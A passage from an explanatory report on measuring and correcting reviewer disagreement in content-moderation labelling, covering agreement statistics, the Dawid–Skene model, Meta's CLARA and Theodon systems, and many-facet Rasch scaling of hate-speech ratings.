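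A higher rate of offensive labels doesn't prove that reviewers made mistakes, since the tweets could differ in content as well as dialect. Sap and colleagues' experiment is better evidence. Reviewers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English. The tweet was the same, so part of the original labelling must have come from what reviewers didn't know or consider. The lower rate isn't necessarily correct, because some reviewers may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also warns that telling reviewers about an author's dialect or race can feed their biases.

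Reviewers who don't know a dialect are likely to misread it in similar ways, and their agreement will then make the wrong labels look reliable. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak African American English are overrepresented on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. It also cites a finding that experts and crowd workers have similar biases when they label hate speech, so checking crowd labels against expert ones may not expose the bias. A statistical model that only compares reviewers with each other will not expose it either.

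Not everyone shares this tendency. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that reviewers with more conservative views rated African American English as more toxic, so a mixed group would at least disagree about some tweets. Artstein and Poesio use the example of two stock analysts to explain why agreement within a mixed group is worth more. An optimist and a pessimist agree less often than two like-minded analysts, but when both say "buy", the advice deserves more trust.

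Training can make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a text-analysis program, Krippendorff warns against hiring close acquaintances, training reviewers thoroughly without documenting the training, and letting them discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus. He writes that these practices yield "deceptively higher" agreement, because a new team with only the written guideline could not reproduce it.

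The dialect studies do not show that training for agreement causes or spreads a shared mistake. To show that, a project would need to measure reviewers' accuracy on posts with trusted labels before and after retraining. Sap and colleagues' result even offers some support for refining the guideline, since telling reviewers about dialect, which is a kind of instruction, changed their labels. But someone first had to suspect the problem, which a high agreement score would not have revealed.

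### Disputed posts that disappear

A project that has passed its agreement threshold still has to decide what to do with the disputed posts. Grimmer and colleagues describe projects that average the labels or let reviewers negotiate informally. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes majority voting, which discards the minority's labels, as the usual practice for machine-learning datasets.

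A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. Grimmer and colleagues reanalyzed 789 press releases from members of the US House of Representatives, each labelled by three people. All three agreed on 68.1% of the releases, and two outvoted the third on another 30.2%. A dataset that kept only the majority label would have a label for more than 98% of the releases but would not show that reviewers had disagreed about nearly a third.

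Deleting disputed posts can be worse. If a project deleted the 20 posts on which A and B disagree, kappa for the other 80 would be 1. The share of flagged posts would be 12.5%, which matches neither A's standard nor B's. The classifier's training data would also contain no posts near the line between flagged and unflagged, where examples are most useful.

Ignoring disagreement between reviewers caused a modest error in the one case that Grimmer and colleagues quantified. They studied how often US senators publicly taunted the other party, using 11,136 speeches labelled by two people. Both people had labelled 379 speeches, and they agreed on 83% of those. Ignoring their disagreement made the rate of taunting about half a percentage point too low, or roughly 9% below the adjusted figure. This estimate depends on the assumptions above and does not come from a comparison with known correct labels.

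Ignoring disagreement between reviewers can also change which classifier appears to be best. Grimmer and colleagues took several models' published results on a benchmark of short phrases labelled for sentiment, and simulated new reviewers who agreed with the original labels 80% of the time. The top model still ranked first in 76.8% of the simulations. A moderation team choosing between two classifiers with similar scores could easily pick the worse one.

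### Definitions that shrink

A project can also raise agreement by asking an easier question. Suppose a guideline tells reviewers to flag any post that contains a listed slur. Reviewers would agree almost perfectly, but they would miss a threat written in coded language and flag people who were reclaiming a slur. Sang and Stanton distinguish the dictionary meaning of words from "latent" content, which a reader has to infer, for example by recognizing sarcasm.

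Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that narrowing the instructions to force agreement risks "buying reliability at the cost of validity". They write that some texts give too little information to settle their meaning, others carry several meanings at once, and others have a clear meaning that fits more than one category. Writers may also be vague on purpose, to express something risky without being punished. This is a familiar tactic in hate speech, and reviewers will miss it if their guideline recognizes only explicit statements.

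Baden and colleagues count disagreement as valid only if it is replicable, meaning that a second team labelling the same posts should split over the same ones. This separates a text with two plausible readings from one that somebody read carelessly. But a moderator can't act on two readings of the same post. A platform might reasonably prefer a narrow rule that it can apply predictably, as long as it doesn't report the number of listed slurs as the amount of hate speech.

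The evidence for this kind of harm is thin. Baden and colleagues argue from theory and from their own experience of labelling texts. The enthymeme project described earlier probably gained some of its agreement by narrowing the question, but that doesn't show the researchers lost anything they wanted to measure. A direct test would apply a broad and a narrow guideline to posts that members of targeted groups had independently identified as attacks, and count how many attacks each guideline missed.

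### Why rare violations lower kappa

Projects that switch from percent agreement to kappa have a different problem, which is that when violations are rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on almost every post. In the invented cases below, two reviewers label the same 1,000 posts and disagree on 10, with each flagging five that the other passes. Only the number of posts they flag changes from case to case.

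| Flagged by each reviewer | Flagged by both | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 99% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 95 | 99% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 0.49 |

In the last row, two people who each flagged 1% of posts at random would agree on about 98% of posts. Reaching 99% closes only about half of the gap between 98% and perfect agreement, so kappa is about one half.

Artstein and Poesio give a shortcut for rare categories:

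$$\kappa \approx \frac{\delta}{\delta + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of posts that both reviewers flag, and $\varepsilon$, which stood for accuracy above, is now half the share on which they disagree. The formula gives the fraction of one reviewer's flags that the other also made, which is 5 out of 10 in the last row. Artstein and Poesio defend the low score. They argue that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that when nearly everything belongs to one category, reviewers can only demonstrate that ability on the rare one.

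Measuring agreement on rare violations takes a large sample. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's advice that each category should be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two reviewers each flag 1% of posts, they would flag the same post by chance about once in every 10,000 posts, so the sample would need 50,000 posts. A project can use a smaller sample by adding posts that are likely to break the rules, but kappa then measures agreement on that sample, not on the ordinary stream of posts.

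### The dispute over Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha also falls when violations are rare, and researchers have argued for years about whether it should. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argued for alpha as the standard measure. Feng criticized alpha and other measures in a 2015 article on mistakes in measuring reliability. Krippendorff (2016) replied in *Misunderstanding Reliability*, and Feng and Zhao (2016) answered him in *Do Not Force Agreement*. Despite its title, their paper is about alpha, not about whether projects should train reviewers to agree. On that question, Krippendorff's warnings about discussion and consensus are stricter than anything in their paper.

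Krippendorff defines reliability as the ability to rely on data. He accepts that checking labels against a trusted standard would be stronger evidence than agreement, but such standards are rarely available. The next best evidence is that other people, working independently from the same written instructions, would produce the same labels. On this view, even frequent agreement between reviewers gives little reason to trust the instructions if almost none of the labels are violations.

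Feng and Zhao say that Krippendorff has changed the definition of reliability, which concerns whether reviewers give consistent results. They also argue that alpha's correction for chance works backwards. People guess more when a task is hard, so more of their agreement should be luck. But in a controlled experiment and a simulation, alpha's estimate of chance agreement fell as the task became harder. Feng and Zhao conclude that alpha instead reflects how unevenly the items are spread across categories. They say high agreement still occurs with low alpha even in samples that meet Krippendorff's test for having enough information.

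Some of the dispute is minor. Feng and Zhao object that alpha penalizes larger samples, but the effect is about 0.003 for A and B's 100 posts by the formula they cite. Krippendorff also found two numerical errors in Feng's article. Feng and Zhao corrected them and blamed faulty software.

The critics later produced more substantial evidence. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment that compared seven measures with reviewers' true reliability across 384 coding sessions. On a scale similar to r-squared, percent agreement scored 0.841 as a predictor of true reliability, while kappa and alpha each scored 0.312. Kappa and alpha tracked how evenly cases were spread across categories almost as closely, at about 0.29, although true reliability did not depend on evenness.

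These results are a good reason not to apply one threshold, such as 0.8, to every dataset. They give less support for relying on percent agreement in moderation, because reviewers who pass every post would score 100%. Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing two or more measures to suit the situation. For rare violations, the raw counts are probably the most useful addition. In the last row of the table, both reviewers flagged 5 posts and only one reviewer flagged another 10, so they disagreed on two thirds of the posts that either of them flagged.

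## How can each reviewer's error rates be estimated and corrected?

When one reviewer flags a post and another passes it, an agreement score shows that they disagree but doesn't help to resolve the disagreement. If a project's staff knew how often each reviewer misses violations and how often each flags harmless posts, they could work out who is more likely to be right. Statisticians have been able to estimate these error rates from the labels alone since the 1970s, and Facebook has built two systems based on this idea.

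### What one flag is worth

Suppose that 5% of posts break the rules, and that two new reviewers, again called A and B, check the same 100,000 posts. A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9, which means that A flags 90% of violating posts and passes 90% of harmless ones. B is more lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99. If they make their mistakes independently, their labels should come out like this:

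| | Posts | Violations among them | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 2,795 | 2,700 | 97% |
| Only A flags | 11,205 | 1,800 | 16% |
| Only B flags | 1,155 | 300 | 26% |
| Neither flags | 84,845 | 200 | 0.2% |

The second row covers posts that only A flags. A flags 90% of the 5,000 violating posts, and B passes 40% of those, which leaves 1,800. A also wrongly flags 10% of the 95,000 harmless posts, and B passes 99% of those, which adds 9,405. So 1,800 of the 11,205 posts in this row, or about 16%, are violations.

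Counting votes treats a post that only A flags and a post that only B flags as the same one-to-one tie. B's flag is stronger evidence than A's because B flags only 1% of harmless posts. Even so, if a platform removed every post that only B flags, about three in four of the removed posts would be harmless.

The rule for ties also greatly affects the estimated share of posts that break the rules. A project that passes every disputed post would report 2.8%, and one that flags every disputed post would report 15.2%. Adding up the probabilities, so that a post with a 16% chance of breaking the rules counts as 0.16 of a violation, gives the correct 5%.

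These probabilities depend on how common violations are. If 30% of posts broke the rules, the chance would be 61% for a post that only A flags and 74% for one that only B flags, so the same labels would justify the opposite decision.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A project could measure A's and B's error rates by testing them on posts with trusted labels, but it may not have any. Dawid and Skene (1979) solved this problem for patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The people who compile these records make errors, and the patient's true answer may never be known. Their model treats the true label as unknown and estimates it together with each person's error rates.

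For yes-or-no labels, the model has one prevalence, $\pi$, and two numbers for each reviewer $j$, a sensitivity $s_j$ and a specificity $c_j$. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if reviewer $j$ flags post $i$ and 0 if the reviewer passes it. If the post is a violation, the probability of the labels it received is

$$V_i = \prod_j s_j^{\,y_{ij}} (1-s_j)^{1-y_{ij}}$$

and if it is harmless, the probability is

$$H_i = \prod_j (1-c_j)^{y_{ij}}\, c_j^{\,1-y_{ij}}$$

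where $j$ runs over the reviewers who labelled that post. Since nobody knows which case applies, the likelihood of the whole dataset weights the two by how common they are:

$$L = \prod_i \big[\pi V_i + (1-\pi) H_i\big]$$

The best estimates are the values of $\pi$, $s_j$ and $c_j$ that make $L$ as large as possible. Dawid and Skene find them by alternating between two steps, a method known as expectation–maximisation, or EM. The first step takes the current error rates as given and calculates each post's chance of being a violation, as in the table above:

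$$q_i = \frac{\pi V_i}{\pi V_i + (1-\pi) H_i}$$

The second step takes those chances as given and recalculates everything else. The new prevalence is the average of $q_i$ over all the posts, and the new error rates are

$$s_j = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, y_{ij}}{\sum_i q_i}, \qquad c_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}$$

with the sums covering the posts that reviewer $j$ labelled. A reviewer's sensitivity is thus the share of probable violations that the reviewer flagged. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing, which Dawid and Skene call a "slow but sure" procedure.

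Labels from two reviewers are not enough to determine all these values, so suppose a third reviewer, C, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, labels the same 100,000 posts as A and B. One way to start is to treat the majority label as correct.

| Sensitivity | True value | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

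The first estimates are too high because each reviewer's own vote helped to decide the majority. The second round replaces the majority label with a probability, which reduces this effect, and further rounds bring the estimates closer to the true values. The labels in this example occur in exactly the proportions the model predicts, which real labels don't. The model also can't detect mistakes that most reviewers share.

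The model also needs enough labels from each reviewer. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (Liu and Wang, 2012) applied it to search results that people had graded on a five-point scale. For each reviewer, the model had to estimate a table, called a confusion matrix, that shows how often the reviewer gives each grade to items that deserve each of the five grades. The data contained 6,008 ratings from 148 people, which was only about two ratings for each of the almost 3,000 values the model had to estimate. The model fitted accidental patterns and lost accuracy as the number of ratings per item fell. A version that pulled each person's error rates towards a common starting assumption lost much less accuracy.

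Estimating error rates can also help enforce agreement between reviewers. Liu and Wang's company trained its reviewers carefully and could afford only one rating for most items. It secretly mixed a small set of test items into everyone's work, and the researchers used those ratings to learn which grades each person confused, so that they could plan tutoring and revise the guideline. A moderation project could do the same with A and B, since a reviewer who misses 40% of violations may need retraining more than a statistical correction.

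### Correcting the total

Once a project knows a reviewer's error rates, it can estimate prevalence in a new sample from one label per post. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation of the usual formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The share of posts that a reviewer flags is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\pi)$$

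Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose C flags 8% of the posts in a new sample. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated share of violations is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. As a check, C would flag 80% of the 4% that are violations (3.2% of all posts) and 5% of the 96% that are harmless (4.8% of all posts), for a total of 8%.

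C's uncorrected labels would give twice the true figure, and three out of five of C's flags would be wrong. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

Small errors in the specificity greatly change the prevalence estimate. If C's specificity were really 0.96, the estimate would be 5.3%, and if it were 0.94, 2.7%. At 0.90 the formula returns a negative number, a sign that the error rates can't be right for this sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a reviewer who does little better than guess.

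### Facebook's first system, CLARA

*CLARA* ("Confidence of Labels and Raters"; Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) described a system that Facebook built to combine reviewers' decisions and estimate how certain each combined decision was. Facebook's reviewers already followed a written protocol, so the system adjusted for the mistakes they still made.

CLARA extends the Dawid–Skene model. It estimates the prevalence of each label, a confusion matrix for each reviewer and the true label of each item. It can also treat a classifier as an extra reviewer that gives each item a score instead of a yes or no. It then estimates how the scores are distributed among items that truly break the rules and among items that don't. CLARA makes these estimates by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws plausible combinations of the values, so each estimate comes with a range of uncertainty.

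Facebook used that uncertainty to decide which posts needed another review. In the example with A, B and C, a post that both A and B flag has a 97% chance of being a violation, so a third opinion is probably unnecessary. A post that only A flags has a 16% chance. If C then passes it, the chance falls to about 4%, which may be certain enough to stop. If C flags it too, the chance rises to 75%, and the post may need a fourth reviewer. Requiring more certainty before stopping means more reviews and fewer mistakes.

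Facebook reported that CLARA saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority vote in a production deployment. This is the best evidence that the approach was useful in real moderation, but 20% is a maximum, and it measures reviews saved, not wrong decisions avoided. The company's graph of the trade-off between cost and accuracy came from a simulation with made-up true labels and mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also reported that, in their experiments, CLARA's estimates of violation rates were unbiased and stayed reliable when review quality changed.

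Any such saving depends on how the majority vote works. A project that asks for a third label only when the first two differ would need one for just 12,360 of the 100,000 posts in the example, and it could do so without estimating anything. A system like CLARA can save more because it can stop after a single review. If A passes a post, the chance that it is a violation is only about 0.6%, so a project that requires 99% certainty would not ask for a second review. But because violations are rare, the project could be 99% certain about each post it passes and still miss a tenth of all violations, since A wrongly passes 500 of the 5,000.

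### Theodon and varying error rates

The basic model gives each reviewer one sensitivity for all violating posts, but an obvious threat is easier to recognise than a coded one. Facebook noticed that its reviewers' mistakes often depended on an item's difficulty, which a classifier's score could indicate. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022) presented a successor, Theodon, in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, and Meta also put it into production.

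Theodon lets prevalence and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity vary with the classifier's score, instead of treating them as fixed numbers. It models each as a curve using a Gaussian process. These curves can take many shapes but change smoothly, so labels at one score also inform the estimates at nearby scores.

Violations often make up less than 0.1% of content on Meta's platforms, so a random sample of 10,000 posts might contain only ten. Meta therefore also uses the classifier to sample likely violations more heavily, then applies weights to correct for this when it estimates prevalence for the whole platform. A simple majority vote is also misleading when violations are rare. With a prevalence of 0.1%, a post that A and B flag and C passes has only about a 10% chance of being a violation. Meta's reviewers may well have better specificity than these invented ones.

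Nguyen and colleagues first tested Theodon on simulated labels. They took the distribution of classifier scores, and the relationship between score and prevalence, from two applications at Meta, but simulated the reviewers. For each combination of settings, they generated 50 datasets, each with 5,000 items, ten reviewers, and three labels per item. Theodon and an older model that also let error rates vary with the score came closest to the true values. Their average errors were mostly similar, but Theodon's uncertainty intervals contained the true values more often. These results show that Theodon can recover error curves like the simulated ones, but not that the mistakes of Meta's reviewers follow such curves.

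The researchers then used two public datasets: sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and song clips labelled by genre. The table shows results with three labels per item, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is larger when a method ranks true positives above everything else, up to a maximum of 1.

| Method | Film reviews | Songs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.893 | 0.714 |
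| Dawid–Skene type | 0.928 | 0.772 |
| Prevalence varies with score, error rates fixed | 0.960 | 0.851 |
| Theodon | 0.965 | 0.862 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 1–4% over the best existing methods. Much of the improvement over a plain Dawid–Skene model came from using the classifier's score, which gives the method extra information about each item. Theodon's main novelty, letting the reviewers' error rates vary as well, added about half a point on film reviews and one point on songs. The older model with varying error rates scored 0.964 on film reviews, practically the same as Theodon.

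Neither dataset involves moderation, and a song's genre or a reviewer's opinion of a film is easier to establish than whether a post is hateful, so the gains might not carry over. The curves could still be useful for training. For the person who had labelled the most film sentences, sensitivity rose with the classifier's score while specificity fell, so this person leaned towards the label that each sentence appeared to fit. In moderation, a reviewer with the same pattern would miss violations that look innocent and flag harmless posts that look bad.

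### What Meta has said since

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a much simpler procedure for estimating the share of the company's removals that were correct. Two people may label a sampled item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. This is a majority vote of three that stops early when the first two agree. *Precision*, updated in December 2025, mentions neither CLARA nor Theodon. That doesn't prove that Meta has abandoned them, especially since both were built to measure prevalence, which is a different figure. But the production evidence for bias adjustment at Meta dates from 2020 and 2022.

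Since then Meta has also been replacing human reviewers with AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI was doing about half of Meta's content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which relied on a Financial Times report, said Meta wanted the share to exceed 90% for certain formats by the end of the year.

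*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Such a comparison requires trusted labels, or at least an estimate of the errors in the labels used as the standard. If tired or badly trained people supplied those labels, some of the AI's apparent mistakes would be correct decisions.

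### Adding difficulty without a classifier

A project that has no classifier score can try to infer from the labels which items are hard. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, extended the Dawid–Skene model in this way, borrowing from educational testing, where some exam questions are harder than others. In the simplest version, the probability that reviewer $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

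$$\sigma(a_j - b_i)$$

Here $a_j$ is the reviewer's ability, with one value for violating items and another for harmless ones, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. A reviewer who catches 90% of violations of average difficulty, where $b_i$ is 0, would catch 67% of those with a difficulty of 1.5 and 98% of those with a difficulty of −1.5. The full model adds two values for each item, one for how sharply it separates able reviewers from weak ones and one for how easily somebody could guess the answer.

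A model that ignores differences in difficulty will predict too many split votes. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of violations. If all violations are equally hard, the three will disagree on 48% of them. But if half are so obvious that everyone catches them, and each reviewer catches only 60% of the other half, the average is still 80% but the three will disagree on only 36%.

Han and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They used about 4,000 dental X-rays, which the same five dentists had checked for early signs of decay, and about 3,000 pairs of sentences labelled by nearly 200 crowd workers. They fitted 18 models to each dataset, generated artificial labels from each model, and checked whether these resembled the real ones. On the X-rays, the Dawid–Skene model reproduced how often each dentist gave a positive label but predicted too many split votes. Only three models passed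 both checks, and all of them included difficulty.

On the crowd workers' labels, no model reproduced the spread of votes convincingly, and the Dawid–Skene model was slightly better at predicting labels left out of the fit than the three difficulty models that had passed on the X-rays. The crowd workers had each labelled far fewer items than the dentists, and more of them seemed to be answering at random. Moderation data could resemble the dentists' labels if a few reviewers label everything, or the crowd workers' labels if many reviewers each label a little. The extended model also still assumes that every item belongs to one of two classes, whereas models of graded severity would place it on a scale.

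### Majority vote is hard to beat

A corrected label is often the same as the majority label. In the example with A, B and C at 5% prevalence, every post that at least two of them flag has at least a 75% chance of being a violation, and every post that only one flags has less than a 7% chance. If the project has to choose yes or no for each post, the model and a majority vote therefore give the same answer for all eight combinations of labels. The model also estimates how certain each answer is, but this is useful only if somebody uses the estimates.

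Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022) tested this on Twitter's own data in *Can we get smarter than majority vote?* They wanted a classifier for "marginally abusive" tweets, which a platform might stop recommending without taking them down. The training data had about 380,000 tweets and 1.9 million labels, typically five per tweet. The baseline was a language model trained on majority votes. Three other methods first estimated each reviewer's accuracy and used it to weight the votes. Two more predicted every reviewer's label separately and then averaged the predictions.

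The classifier trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 0.6861 on the same precision–recall measure, and the one trained on majority votes scored 0.6854. The difference was not statistically significant. The other four methods scored between 0.660 and 0.682. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag suggest that errors in estimating the reviewers' accuracy may outweigh the benefit of the correction.

However, the test favoured the baseline, because the "correct" labels in the test set were majority votes, so a method that rightly departed from the majority would have been marked wrong. A fair comparison would need a few thousand tweets with labels from a more trusted source. The dataset was also so large that the baseline did about as well with 80% of it, which left little room for a method that extracts more from each label. The researchers think individual labels might help more where data are scarce.

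Other comparisons also found little or no benefit from correction in well-run projects. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that methods based on confusion matrices had lower average accuracy than majority vote across its datasets. It notes that projects often collect five or more labels per item and screen their workers, which makes majority vote very competitive. Liu and Wang found that majority vote came surprisingly close to their best model on the search ratings. They thought this was likely because their reviewers were well trained and knew that the company was checking their work. If so, training and adjustment partly substitute for each other, since training that makes reviewers more similar leaves fewer differences to correct. Theodon's tests used three labels per item from ordinary crowd workers, which is closer to the conditions in which correction helps.

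A project may gain more by keeping uncertainty in the labels than by refining how votes are combined. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag got slightly better results when they trained on the share of reviewers who had flagged a tweet instead of a yes-or-no label. For majority voting, the score rose from 0.6811 to 0.6832. In a simulation by Han and colleagues, training on the most likely label did much worse than training on probabilities, and worse even than drawing each label at random according to its probability. With probabilities, a post that only B flags would enter the training data as 26% likely to be violating, whereas a vote would be tied.

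## How can strict and lenient reviewers be placed on one scale?

In the Dawid–Skene model and Facebook's two systems, each post either breaks the rules or doesn't, so a reviewer who departs from the true label has made a mistake. This doesn't suit reviewers A and B from the first example if they rank the posts in the same order but set different thresholds for breaking the rules. To model this kind of difference, Kennedy and colleagues' Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley, places comments and reviewers on the same continuous scale.

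### Ten questions instead of one

The researchers first described eight levels of speech about groups of people. Calls for genocide are at the top, followed by violence, dehumanisation, hostility, bias, neutral comments, counterspeech and supportive comments. They then wrote questions that apply to different parts of this range. They objected to the usual single label because a reviewer who has to answer yes or no can't express doubt, and because when two reviewers differ, their labels don't show which part of the definition they disagree on.

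| What the question asks about | Answers offered | Answers after merging | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 5 | 5 | −2.62 |
| Disrespect | 5 | 5 | −2.26 |
| Attacking or defending the group | 5 | 4 | −1.10 |
| Insult | 5 | 4 | −0.94 |
| Calling the group inferior | 5 | 2 | −0.51 |
| Dehumanisation | 5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Humiliation | 5 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Hate speech (yes, no or unclear) | 3 | 2 | 0.86 |
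| Call for violence | 5 | 2 | 2.22 |
| Call for mass killing | 5 | 2 | 3.11 |

Most questions offered five answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers merged some answers after the labelling, and *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) lists how many remained. The difficulties are estimates from the model described below.

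The project recruited crowd workers in the United States as reviewers through Amazon Mechanical Turk in August and September 2019. It paid each reviewer $7 for a batch of 26 comments, which took a median of 49 minutes. The comments came from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Because hate speech is rare, the researchers used preliminary models to select more comments likely to be hateful or supportive.

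For each comment, reviewers said whether it was about a group defined by, for example, race, religion or gender. Those who said no skipped most of the questions. The project also tried to reduce differences in reviewers' knowledge before it modelled the differences that remained. The survey underlined known slurs and showed which group a word might insult when a reviewer moved the mouse over it. The yes-or-no question came with a written definition of hate speech.

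### How the batches connect the reviewers

Suppose half of a project's reviewers label one set of comments, the other half label a different set, and the first half flag three times as many. The first half may have lower thresholds for flagging, or their comments may be worse. No statistical model can separate these explanations using the labels alone, so both halves need to label some of the same comments.

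Kennedy and colleagues built this overlap into every batch. They put ordinary comments into groups of four that ranged from probably supportive to probably hateful, and randomly assigned each group to four batches, so each comment was due to get four ratings. Each batch had five such groups, so a reviewer saw 20 ordinary comments. The other six comments in the batch came from a reference set of 70 anchor items, which the researchers had chosen by hand as examples of the levels. Each anchor item received between 500 and 1,200 ratings.

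The researchers then checked that the design had linked all the reviewers and comments in a single network, which allows two reviewers with no comment in common to be compared through other reviewers. Any two reviewers or comments were at most six links apart, and 3.6 on average. Each batch also contained a mix of comments, so nobody would seem lenient just because they had drawn 26 mild ones.

### The many-facet Rasch model

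The model comes from educational testing. Georg Rasch's original version, published in 1960, separates the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of the questions. In the late 1980s John Linacre extended it to work that examiners mark, by adding a term for each examiner. The "facets" are the separate influences on a rating, which in this project are the comment, the question and the reviewer:

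$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \text{comment score} - \text{difficulty} - \text{severity} - \text{step threshold}$$

The left side compares two neighbouring answers that reviewer $j$ could give to question $i$ about comment $n$. $p_{nijk}$ is the probability of answer $k$, and $p_{nij(k-1)}$ is the probability of the next milder answer, such as "agree" if $k$ is "strongly agree". The logarithm is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and positive when the more hateful one is more likely.

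The project's goal is to estimate each comment's score, which is higher for more hateful comments. A question's difficulty is how hateful a comment has to be before reviewers tend to give the more hateful answers. Many comments are negative in sentiment but few call for mass killing, so the first question has the lowest difficulty and the last has the highest.

The reviewer's severity is a threshold. A reviewer with high severity gives **fewer** hateful ratings, just as a severe examiner gives low marks, because the "mark" in this model is hatefulness. Reviewer A, who flagged 30 posts to B's 10, is stricter in the everyday sense but would have the lower severity.

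The step threshold measures how hard it is to move from answer $k-1$ to answer $k$. The project used a version called the partial credit model, which lets thresholds differ between questions because "strongly agree" may be a bigger step on one question than on another. A question with only two answers has a single step, and its threshold can be set to 0.

Suppose a comment has a score of 0.5 and the yes-or-no question about hate speech has a difficulty of 0.86. For a reviewer with a severity of −1, the right side is 0.5 − 0.86 + 1 = 0.64, which gives a 65% chance of answering yes. For a reviewer with a severity of +1, it is 0.5 − 0.86 − 1 = −1.36, which gives a 20% chance. These two reviewers will often answer differently about the same comment, and neither answer counts as a mistake in the model.

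The same arithmetic works for questions with more than two answers. Suppose the question about humiliation, which has a difficulty of 0.63, offers the answers "disagree", "neither" and "agree", with thresholds of −1 and +1 invented for this example. The first reviewer would answer "agree" for this comment 43% of the time, and the second 5%.

### What the adjustment does to a score

Imagine that comments P and Q each get two yes and two no answers to the hate-speech question, so a vote would be tied for both. All four of P's reviewers have a severity of +1, and all four of Q's have a severity of −1. An even split makes the right side of the equation 0, so P's score is 0.86 + 1 = 1.86 and Q's is 0.86 − 1 = −0.14. UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* describes scores above 0.5 as approximately hate speech and scores between −1 and 0.5 as neutral or ambiguous, so P would count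 as hate speech and Q would not.

Four yes-or-no answers are weak evidence, however. The standard error of each score would be at least 1, so either score could easily be off by a unit or two. One reason to ask ten questions is that four reviewers then give up to 40 answers about each comment.

The Rasch model also needs much less data from each reviewer than a full table of error rates does. It estimates only one value per person, from as many as 260 answers. Liu and Wang's model of search ratings had to estimate about 20 values per person and lost accuracy when ratings were scarce.

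One value per reviewer is enough only if the reviewer's threshold is the same for every comment and question. In the example, the first reviewer's odds of answering yes are 7.4 times the second's, and the model relies on the strong assumption that this ratio holds for every other comment. But Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that severity varied with the group a comment targeted.

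Kennedy and colleagues deliberately chose this restrictive model. More flexible models, like the fullest one that Han and colleagues fitted to dental X-rays, let some items separate good reviewers from weak ones more sharply than others do. If the hate speech questions could differ in this way, one question might be harder than another for mild comments and easier for extreme ones, so the questions would have no fixed order of difficulty. A Rasch model rules this out, which makes the scale easier to interpret, but the data have to fit the model. The restriction seems reasonable here because the model assumes every question separates comments equally sharply, with a value of 1, and the estimates for the ten questions ranged from 0.87 to 1.12.

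The labels can't determine where zero is on the scale, because adding one unit to every comment's score and every reviewer's severity wouldn't change any predictions. Like any correction, this one needs a reference point from outside the labels.

### Consistency instead of agreement

Under this model, a project should often expect reviewers to disagree. Kennedy and colleagues write that it is "not essential" for different reviewers to give the same answer about a comment. If two reviewers have very different severities and always agree, something is wrong with either their answers or the estimates.

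The model requires each reviewer to be self-consistent, because the project can subtract a reviewer's threshold only if it stays constant. This reasoning underlies the claim that removing bias "supersedes" agreement as a check on quality.

The project measured consistency with a statistic called infit. For each answer, the model gives an expected value $E$ and a variance $V$, which is how far answers should typically stray from that expectation. Infit compares the actual straying with the predicted amount:

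$$\text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x - E)^2}{\sum V}$$

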